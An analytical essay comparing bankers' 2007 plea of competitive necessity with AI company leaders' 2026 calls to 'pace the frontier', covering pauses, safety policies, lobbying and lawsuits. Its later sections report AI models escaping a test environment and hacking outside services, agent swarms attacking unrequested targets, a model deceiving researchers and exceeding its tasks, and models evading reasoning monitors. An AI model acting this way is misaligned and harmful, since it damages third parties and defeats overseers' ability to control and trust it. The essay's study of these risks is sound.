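In *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, Kim, Plosser and Santos warned that policies aimed at a whole banking system are more likely than rules for single banks to provoke large responses with unintended consequences. Prince's request had assumed that everyone who mattered was regulated, which was a poor description a decade later, whether or not it was fair in 2007.

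The large banks that pulled back also provide some evidence of what happens to banks that hold back while rivals carry on. They gave up business to nonbanks for years and remained very large. But this is a weak test of Prince's fear about a bank acting alone, because the biggest banks were all under the same pressure. A banker who left one of them because of the guidance could not escape it by joining another, although he could by joining a nonbank.

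### Banks ask for the rule to go

Much of the lending that moved was private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The guidance was only one reason private credit grew, since investors also wanted higher returns than ordinary bonds offered. But banks argued that the guidance "hamstrung them against nonbank rivals", as Hill (2025) put it in *OCC, FDIC Scrap Obama-Era Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

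The two agencies agreed, and on December 5, 2025, they announced that they were rescinding both the guidance and the 2014 answers (OCC, 2025). They called the documents "overly restrictive" and said they had contributed to the banks losing market share and to the growth of lenders outside regulatory oversight, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025). The agencies replaced them with eight general considerations for managing the risk.

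The OCC and FDIC also had a legal reason for withdrawing the guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the guidance counted as a rule, but the agencies had never formally submitted it to Congress. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* reported this and said the agencies had left open the possibility of issuing a revised version. The Federal Reserve did not withdraw its version that day. *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, called it an open question whether the Federal Reserve's version had any legal effect. The firm expected the withdrawal to be a welcome relief to banks and perhaps to increase competition in private credit.

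Prince had argued that competition made a common rule necessary, while in 2025 the banks argued that it made the existing rule unfair. The two arguments are consistent, because both start from the claim that a bank cannot hold back while others lend. A bank whose rivals are exempt from a rule is better off if the rule is either extended to them or removed. In the table, removing the rule takes the bank from -6 to -4, and extending it takes the bank to 0. If the loans really are a bad bargain when every bank makes them, the bank should prefer extension, which gains it three times as much.

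Banks may have preferred removing the limit for several reasons, and only the first below is compatible with their plea of competitive necessity. They may have thought Congress would never agree to limit private credit funds, so removal was the best they could get. They may have thought the loans were good business and the limit was too tight, which fits the finding that nonbanks' standards were no laxer. Or, like the banks in the rescue version of the example, they may have expected taxpayers to share any losses.

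With the guidance gone, banks supervised by the two agencies decide for themselves how much risk to take on buyout loans, subject to general principles. Their position is close to the one Prince described in 2007, except that many of their competitors are now funds rather than banks.

### Rules that reach every lender

Common rules are harder to avoid when they cover an activity instead of a type of firm. The mortgage standards the Federal Reserve adopted under Bernanke applied to every lender, so a borrower turned down by a bank could not legally get the same unaffordable loan from a mortgage company. Bair said enforcement was still weaker for nonbanks, because the government had an elaborate system for examining banks but nothing comparable for other lenders. Such a rule removes the competitive pressure only if someone checks that every competitor follows it.

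The Naked Capitalism post called for the Federal Reserve to reduce the rewards for risk by raising interest rates, and opposed letting regulators decide which risks a bank could take. Higher rates affect banks, funds and mortgage companies alike, and lenders can't escape them by changing regulators. They also make borrowing more expensive for businesses and households that had nothing to do with the boom, so a central bank will hesitate to use them against one kind of reckless lending.

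Any of these measures is hard to pass when it would do the most good. Bair said it was very difficult to get anything done in Washington while everybody was still making a profit, including borrowers who could keep refinancing. Paulson thought Congress needed a very visible crisis before it would do something so controversial. This difficulty partly excuses bankers who never asked, since they would probably have failed. It also gives more weight to the few early attempts, such as the newspaper advertisement that Vanasek proposed at Washington Mutual three years before Prince spoke to Paulson.

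## How much do AI companies' statements about the race resemble the bankers' plea?

Prince asked about a common rule in private, a few weeks before the buyout boom ended, whereas leaders of AI companies have asked for one in public while their own boom continues. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

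The signatories worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next AI systems. They thought this might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Meta's chief AI scientist; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. So some of the people who decide how fast their companies move were saying that competition made it hard to slow down.

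Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." But being unwilling to stop is different from being unable to. The signatories as a group asked only for the option to slow down and did not say that anyone should use it yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

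### What the leaders said they could do alone

Pachocki (2026) went further than the letter in *An Alien Mind*, published on September 6. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out the awkward timing. OpenAI had released its GPT-6 Astra model three days earlier, and on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, it reported that its researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of their own.

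In a passage quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thought broader interventions were also required. On this view, a company can hold back alone, but its restraint will not be enough to make AI safe. Prince, by contrast, had said that no major bank could stop making buyout loans on its own.

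Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI, though he added that this must not excuse recklessness. In *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), published on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), a commentator called this standard arms-race reasoning. He thought that someone who argues both that his own company must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will act only on the first claim.

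Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly building AI and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

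Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its rivals did, but the limits on speed depended on others. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. This is what a common rule does for the two banks in the earlier example.

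*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) collects the replies other leaders gave the same day. "Dario is right," wrote Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. All three supported slowing the industry, but none committed his company to slowing down alone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the companies they govern. Thomas had made much the same objection when he compared Prince to a lemming.

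In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also disclosed a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this offer extremely small.

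Prince thought buyout loans on those terms were a bad bargain for the lender, but Amodei does not consider building AI undesirable. He wants the industry to keep building it, only more slowly, so he cites competition to explain the pace and defends the building itself on its merits.

### Safety policies that allow for rivals

The companies' safety policies, which set out the safeguards a company will have in place before it trains or releases a dangerous model, also mention competitors. Companies revise these policies often, so any clause may have changed since the date given. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed. It also had to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than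 the other developer's.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. This is the bankers' argument that somebody else would make the loans, adopted in advance as company policy. If it did lower its safeguards, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate. The February 2026 revision separated what the company would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. In it, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

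Google DeepMind made a similar argument in the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them.

These clauses resemble Countrywide's rule of matching any product a competitor offered, although OpenAI's was stricter because it required the company to remain safer than the rival it was responding to. Two companies that kept such a promise could not lower each other's safety standards, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. But a third company that had made no such promise could lead both to lower their standards nearly to its own.

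A bank that had published such a clause in 2005 would at least have told its shareholders and regulators when it would lower its standards. The AI companies deserve some credit for publishing theirs. But a company that announces when it will follow its rivals also tells them that its caution will not last if they ignore it.

### Has anyone compared them with Prince?

Hardly anyone seems to have compared what AI leaders say about the pace of development with what Prince said about buyout loans. The debate over Amodei's proposals does draw on banking, but to discuss supervision. Amodei cited the government supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that those supervisors matter only because the government can back them with serious penalties. Amodei and Karpf disagreed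 about how to enforce a common rule, which is a separate question from Prince's claim that he needed one.

Prince's remark applies more literally to the investment boom in AI. An executive who buys data centers because his rivals are buying them, while expecting the boom to end badly, is risking his investors' money much as Prince did. According to Quartz, the "trap" Amodei described in an earlier essay was the trillions of dollars at stake in AI. But he and Pachocki want time to prevent a loss of control over the technology, which could happen even if every data center earned a profit.

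### Rivals, staff and the law

AI leaders are about as vague as Prince was on what a company would lose by holding back alone. The employees wrote of intense pressure, and Amodei of commercial incentives that can cause a race to the bottom, but neither estimated the loss. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, holding back has hurt the company commercially, but it is still ahead.

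Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing makes the risks worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and said its potential market was worth $30 trillion. A leader with these prospects can lose ground without failing, so the pressure looks more like Merrill Lynch's wish to stay first than Fannie Mae's fear of shrinking to nothing.

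Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He was describing the shareholder pressure that Foley thought had frightened bank executives in 2007. Citigroup was already public when Prince took over, so he could not choose to avoid that pressure. An AI company that is still private can avoid it by staying private, and one that goes public has less right to complain about its shareholders later.

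The claim that somebody else would do the work anyway is more convincing for AI than it was for CDOs, which depended on a few banks. Several companies can train frontier models, and some are in China. But Amodei concedes that a company at the front "accelerates the field", presumably because others learn from its methods and hurry to catch up. If the leader slowed down, the others would advance more slowly too, even if none of them chose to hold back. By contrast, a bank that refuses a loan doesn't change its rivals' ability to lend.

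AI companies' statements resemble the bankers' plea least on hiring and keeping staff. Prince feared that caution would drive his bankers away, whereas Amodei describes people joining Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), liked this dynamic but suspected that some candidates name whatever practice they think will help them get hired.

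More than a thousand AI company employees have signed a letter asking for the means to slow down, and no such letter exists from the buyout bankers of 2007. But some researchers would leave a company that stopped training new models. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) proposes that the company move them to safety research and products instead of firing them, and resume training if its pause does not lead others to pause. This limits what the company can lose, although he admits that rivals' reactions would be hard to interpret and that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

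Amodei and Prince make nearly the same legal argument. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competition law treats an agreement between rivals to hold back their products as a cartel. Prince also thought the banks could not legally agree to stop. This part of the plea is sound in both cases, but it excuses only the lack of an agreement, because no competition law forbids one company to slow down by itself.

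### A danger they describe themselves

Prince's plea did not cover the mortgage holdings, because his traders had thought them safe. AI leaders' plea covers building AI, the activity that might do the damage, and they see the danger in it. Besides Amodei's warning about the swarm, Pachocki has written that he fears nobody is prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

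It is weaker as an excuse, though, for the same reason. If a catastrophe follows, these executives cannot claim that nobody foresaw it. They will have to show that stopping would have been worse than the outcome they publicly feared.

The AI leaders' public warnings give other people time to act, which Prince's private question to Paulson did not. Legislators were already pressing for action on AI in September 2026, when the industry's most profitable years probably still lay ahead. Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that suited them, and the writer on Huxiu thought outside audits and mandatory standards would turn the American companies' position into law. A warning can be sincere and still help the company that gives it, so this openness is better evidence that the leaders believe their warnings than that they would accept losses to act on them.

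### The careful company at the front

Some people argue that AI will be safer if careful companies lead, whereas no banker claimed that the crash would be less severe if Citigroup made more of the buyout loans. Amodei's version of the argument is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that responsible practices are possible and pushes its rivals to adopt them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

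The blogger Scott Alexander defends something closer to that rush as a fallback. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the idea that a careful company must "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, pause together for the length of their lead, and spend that time on safety research with very advanced systems. He calls this plan dangerous.

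Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Alexander's plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thought it was the same in practice as a technology entrepreneur's openly domineering call to race. In both, the people racing believe that they are the good guys and must get there first. Any company in a race can believe this about itself, and the belief gives it a reason to speed up.

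The argument for joining the race works only if a careful company reduces the risk more by leading than it increases the risk by making everyone hurry. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. The careful company then reduces the risk by taking the lead. But if the time lost to hurrying adds 12 points, the chance of disaster with the careful company in front is 22 percent, higher than if it had never joined. Nobody knows the real figures. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

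Amodei also concedes in a footnote that a company can set a good example without leading, though the example has less force. Mowshowitz, responding to this point, considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and does not think spreading them is worth the extra haste.

This argument weakens the plea of competitive necessity. A company that says it has no choice is asking to be excused, but one that joins a race because it expects to improve the outcome has made a choice and is defending it. That defense may be good, but it needs different evidence. The company has to show that it is more careful than its rivals and that it will use its lead to work on safety when the time comes.

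### Rivalry between states

American regulators cannot write rules for Chinese AI companies the way they could for American mortgage lenders. Amodei wrote that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian ones, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead" and create a serious security risk. Falling behind could mean losing military power, a much larger loss than a bank's share of the buyout market.

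This difference strengthens the plea more than any other. The writer on Huxiu gives the plea some support by arguing that a country that slows down while behind will never catch up, and that China should keep to its own pace. He was not speaking for the Chinese government, but his reasoning would appeal to any government in second place.

But Amodei's own condition limits the argument. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can slow down by up to eight months without China overtaking them. Competition with China also does not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have to hurry to beat each other. And it suits companies to mention China, just as it suited supporters of Citigroup's merger to mention foreign banks.

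The size of the lead matters less to people who think that safety will take a long time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and that an agreement with China was therefore probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, before negotiating, to show China that America was serious. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei also supports talks with China, and in November he welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he would not pause first.

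### Harm to people outside the company

*Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned a few days before Amodei's September essay and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Bankers also gambled with other people's livelihoods, since the recession cost many people their jobs and taxpayers paid for the rescues. But Citigroup's shareholders lost most of their money too. If a swarm of agents took over the internet, Amodei estimated the damage at perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of it would fall on people with no stake in the company that had trained the agents.

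The plea is weaker when an AI company makes it, because the company is weighing its own loss against a danger to everybody else. When Prince said that refusing would cost Citigroup too much, he was mostly weighing one loss to his bank against another. The AI company's position resembles that of the banks that expected a rescue. It could truthfully say that its rivals would gain if it stopped and still be profiting from a race that was bad for the public.

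AI leaders would answer that the public also gains from speed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is right, more people would die with each year of delay. This is a serious argument, but it is a reason to build AI quickly even without competitors, and even Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research would be worthwhile.

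Legal liability could bring the company's interests closer to the public's. Amodei wrote in November that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying new safety laws should not protect them from such claims. He also thought liability would not be enough without regulation. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one would cost it nothing more.

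## What do the tests used on banks show when put to AI companies?

OpenAI held back on its own in the summer of 2026 and was still one of the leading AI companies that autumn. That makes it the best case for the four tests: whether a firm had a workable alternative, what it knew, whether it sought a common rule, and whether its plea covers the decisions that did the harm. A company's actions are better evidence here than its leaders' essays, which are easy to publish.

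### Pauses, a shelved model and restricted access

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Separately, on August 7 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, its next flagship model, because early evidence suggested that it might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. The policy therefore required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

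According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from rewards. As of August 18, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the slowdown began. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

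OpenAI held back again later that month. It had planned to launch an upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so the delay was about two to six weeks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis then ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

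So a frontier company can pause for weeks and keep its place near the top. This is better evidence than Prince offered for his claim that Citigroup could not stop, but it shows little about the effects of a long pause. If every company released an improved flagship model every eight weeks, a two-week pause would put a company a quarter of a release behind, and a six-month pause would put it more than three releases behind. No frontier company has paused for six months, just as no bank in the supervisors' studies stopped buyout lending for a year.

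OpenAI also gave up little by shelving the upgrade. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so customers already had new models. A model that deceives its testers is a bad product whatever its maker thinks about the pace of AI. The announcement also came one day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when a show of restraint was useful. Still, the announcement partly answered a complaint in a September 16 TechRadar opinion piece, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, that none of the leaders calling for a slowdown had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

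Anthropic has restricted access to its strongest models, which costs it sales. But it can keep using those models in its own research, so the restriction probably slows its customers more than it slows Anthropic. Its best publicly available model still topped the November ranking.

In a November 30 post by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation had hurt it competitively, and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to a summary titled *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Both claims are plausible, and both are much weaker than Prince's claim that he would have had no people left. OpenAI is a private company that does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders cannot easily check these claims or tell whether customers or investors drew back in August.

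### What OpenAI and Anthropic staff knew

OpenAI published its worries about GPT-6 Astra when it released the model. One of the company's main safeguards is a set of monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and look for signs of trouble. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra-class models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. It learned this largely from tests in which its researchers told the model to evade them. It also reported that Astra was less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

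That comparison gives OpenAI a reason to release Astra that has nothing to do with rivals, since Astra behaved better than the model it replaced. If the reason is good, the company doesn't need to plead competitive necessity. But the comparison can mislead, because people give more capable models more work. If a new model breaks the rules half as often per task and does ten times as many tasks, it breaks them five times as often in total. Each breach can also do more damage when the model is a better hacker.

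Anthropic's staff have been at least as blunt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. This was his own estimate, not a company finding, but he holds a job in which he would be expected to know. Vanasek, who held a similar position at Washington Mutual, raised his worries inside the bank in 2004 and described them publicly six years later.

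The inquiries needed subpoenas to learn what bankers had known, but anyone can read much of what AI companies know, so OpenAI or Anthropic would find it very hard to plead ignorance. Relying on public disclosures also distorts comparisons between companies, because the one that publishes the most frightening findings may be the one that tests most thoroughly. An unalarming safety report could mean a safer model or weaker tests, and readers usually cannot tell which. It would therefore be unfair to judge Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX more kindly than OpenAI just because their staff have said less.

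### The rules they asked for

AI leaders publicly asked for a common rule, and Washington mostly turned them down. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their warnings met "political intransigence". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Fox News that a company that believed its technology was unsafe should just stop and did not need anybody to force it, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese site ifeng. He added that the government already had enough tools for such problems.

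Kratsios was right that nobody is preventing these companies from stopping, which counts against them on the test of alternatives. But the leaders had also said that one company's restraint would not be enough to make AI safe, and telling them to "just stop" does not address that. In the two-bank example, a bank that stays out prevents 20 of the 28 in losses even though its rival keeps lending. An AI company that stops may prevent far less of the harm if a rival trains much the same model a few months later.

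"We can't pause," Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "because the Chinese won't pause." By September 17 he was saying that AI companies could "stop any time", according to the headline of WOAI's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026). If a national pause would give China the lead, so would a decision by every American AI company to stop, though he presumably did not expect that to happen.

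Sacks, who had accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the public's fears were becoming "a panic". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline AI companies. Constantin adds that Europe had already chosen liability, with strict rules due to start on December 9. A liability law applies to every company that sells in the market, so it is a common rule too. Sacks and Amodei disagreed mainly about whether a common rule should act before or after the harm.

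The charge of regulatory capture deserves serious consideration because compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If outside audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $20 billion and 20 percent at a company with $100 million. The large company could welcome the audits for that reason alone. A rule that applied only to frontier companies would avoid this problem, although it would still make catching up more expensive.

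Amodei's November plan is aimed at frontier companies. Besides the speed limits and liability already described, it would let the government block risky training runs. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would be among the first companies affected, which is some evidence against Sacks's charge. But a speed limit also protects whichever company is ahead when it takes effect, just as a limit that shrank every bank's CDO business equally would have kept Merrill Lynch in first place.

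The plan also gives a rough measure of how much competition matters to Anthropic. The company has promised to wait 14 days on its own, and Amodei would accept a legal wait of 60 to 90. If the two waits are comparable and he means both, competition shortens the wait for each new model by 46 to 76 days. No banker put a number like this on the plea of competitive necessity. Anthropic also can't use that plea to excuse failing to do anything it could have done in the 14 days.

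On September 29 Trump said that he and a group of AI leaders had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the two-bank example, a promise to hold back fails because either bank gains 2 by breaking it. External reviews can make such a promise hold if they expose a company that breaks it and the company then loses more than 2 through lost customers or government anger. When companies police themselves, it is hard to know whether the reviews would do this.

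OpenAI has proposed something stricter. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the post of November 30, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going further. To help set the thresholds, the company decided to publish the trend in its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That gives rivals useful information, so OpenAI is giving up a small advantage as well as making a statement. But it left open where the first threshold would be and how a company would pass it, so no company can yet tell whether the rule would ever make it wait.

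### The rules they fought

A company's lobbying is the better check, as it was for the bankers who objected to guidance on risky mortgages. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

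If Bores is right, OpenAI has fought a common rule of nearly the kind it says it wants. Outside audits are less drastic than the thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed, and a company prepared to stop at a threshold should be able to accept an auditor. OpenAI could reasonably reply that fifty sets of state rules would be worse than one national rule. But it cannot easily use the bankers' best objection, that the rule would bind them but not their competitors, because a state law normally applies to every company that does business in the state. Anthropic and Google would have faced the same audits.

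Bores's example isn't enough to rank the companies, because it covers one company and a handful of state proposals and comes from an opponent. A fair test would compare what each company said about each AI safety bill, what its lobbyists and trade associations asked legislators to change, and how much it gave to candidates on either side. Federal lobbying reports help only a little, because companies have to disclose what they spent and which subjects they lobbied on, but not whether they wanted a bill to pass. On this test, OpenAI's record is mixed, and the other companies can't yet be judged.

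### Decisions that rivals could not force

Even a sound plea of competitive necessity covers only the decisions that competition affects, so Prince's plea did not cover Citigroup's mortgage losses. An AI company makes many decisions, and competitive pressure on them varies widely.

| Decision | Could rivals force it? | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When to release a model | Plausibly, since customers can switch | Slowed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
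| How fast to scale up training | Plausibly, since stronger models also speed up research | Paused for two weeks and held back its largest run |
| Whether to monitor models in training | Hardly, though monitoring uses scarce computing power | Widened its monitoring after the July attack |
| Whether to report accidents | No, though a candid company may look worse than a silent one | Had no formal policy for public reports in early September |

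OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but it wrote in August that it had not covered every training run in which models used tools. After the attack it extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, so 10,000 chips running those models would require about 2,000 more to watch them. OpenAI could have used those chips for research, so competition did give it some reason to skimp. But it expanded the monitoring in the middle of the race and released its flagship about two weeks after describing the new system, so rivals probably had not made this impossible in June.

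Reporting accidents puts a company at even less of a disadvantage. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that he wanted a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but "right now we don't have one", and that other companies didn't either. On September 21, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI called for common incident-reporting protocols. A shared protocol would help, because a company that reports its accidents while others say nothing looks more dangerous than they do. Citigroup had the same problem with its subprime exposure in 2007, and the SEC still fined it. By November 18, OpenAI's account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, had a section on incident response and disclosure, so it had not needed to wait for other companies.

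The same reasoning applies to Google. According to ifeng, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in September that Google's Gemini had attacked three companies that spring. Competition might conceivably have hurried Google into giving Gemini too much freedom, but no competitor could have decided for Google how soon to tell the public.

Companies can also write down why they think a training run is safe before they continue it. On September 28, the day it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that such documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called a full safety case, a structured argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI can write this documentation without being required to. If the evidence were bad, the delay might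 matter commercially, but the bad evidence would also justify waiting.

The hardest cases fall between these groups. On September 8 OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the GPT-6 Astra it was selling, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. A company can publicly delay a release while its researchers keep using the stronger model internally, where rivals cannot see it. If the danger comes from models escaping during training and testing, as it did in July, delaying a release does little about it, and a plea of competitive necessity that excuses release dates would not excuse that accident.

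### Staff who left because their company kept going

Prince said his bankers would leave if he stopped lending, but in 2026 some AI researchers left because their companies had not slowed down. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

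These resignations show that a company can also lose staff by going too fast, which Prince never considered. But two people are too small and unrepresentative a sample to show that companies lose more staff by going fast than by going slowly. A researcher who quits over the danger to humanity makes news, whereas one who is bored by caution takes a job at a faster company and says nothing. Someone who leaves the AI industry in protest also hurts only their old company, whereas a banker who left Citigroup would have strengthened a rival.

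The employees' letter is broader evidence, but signing it was a smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the signers went on working. Many of them might object if their own company stopped alone while others made the discoveries. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon's warning and stayed at Anthropic, which he thinks is trying its best, and those two choices are consistent.

OpenAI's August pause might have tested Prince's fear of losing staff, but it lasted only two weeks and smaller training runs continued, so researchers had little reason to look elsewhere. Bankers in 2007 could rely on everyone assuming that their staff wanted to do more deals, but AI executives can no longer rely on everyone assuming that their staff want to keep going. An AI company that claims it would lose staff by stopping should therefore have to give some evidence, such as staff surveys or where people went during earlier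 delays.

### A lawsuit that quotes the leaders

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

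Citigroup's shareholders sued over their own losses, whereas Public Citizen objects in this suit to a risk that falls on everybody else. Chandler decided most of the Citigroup case on the ground that directors are free to take risks with their company's money, but that freedom does not obviously answer Public Citizen's objection. The plaintiffs, however, have to persuade a judge to stop an activity before the harm they fear has happened, and Chandler thought it was hard to tell a reckless risk from an unlucky one even afterward.

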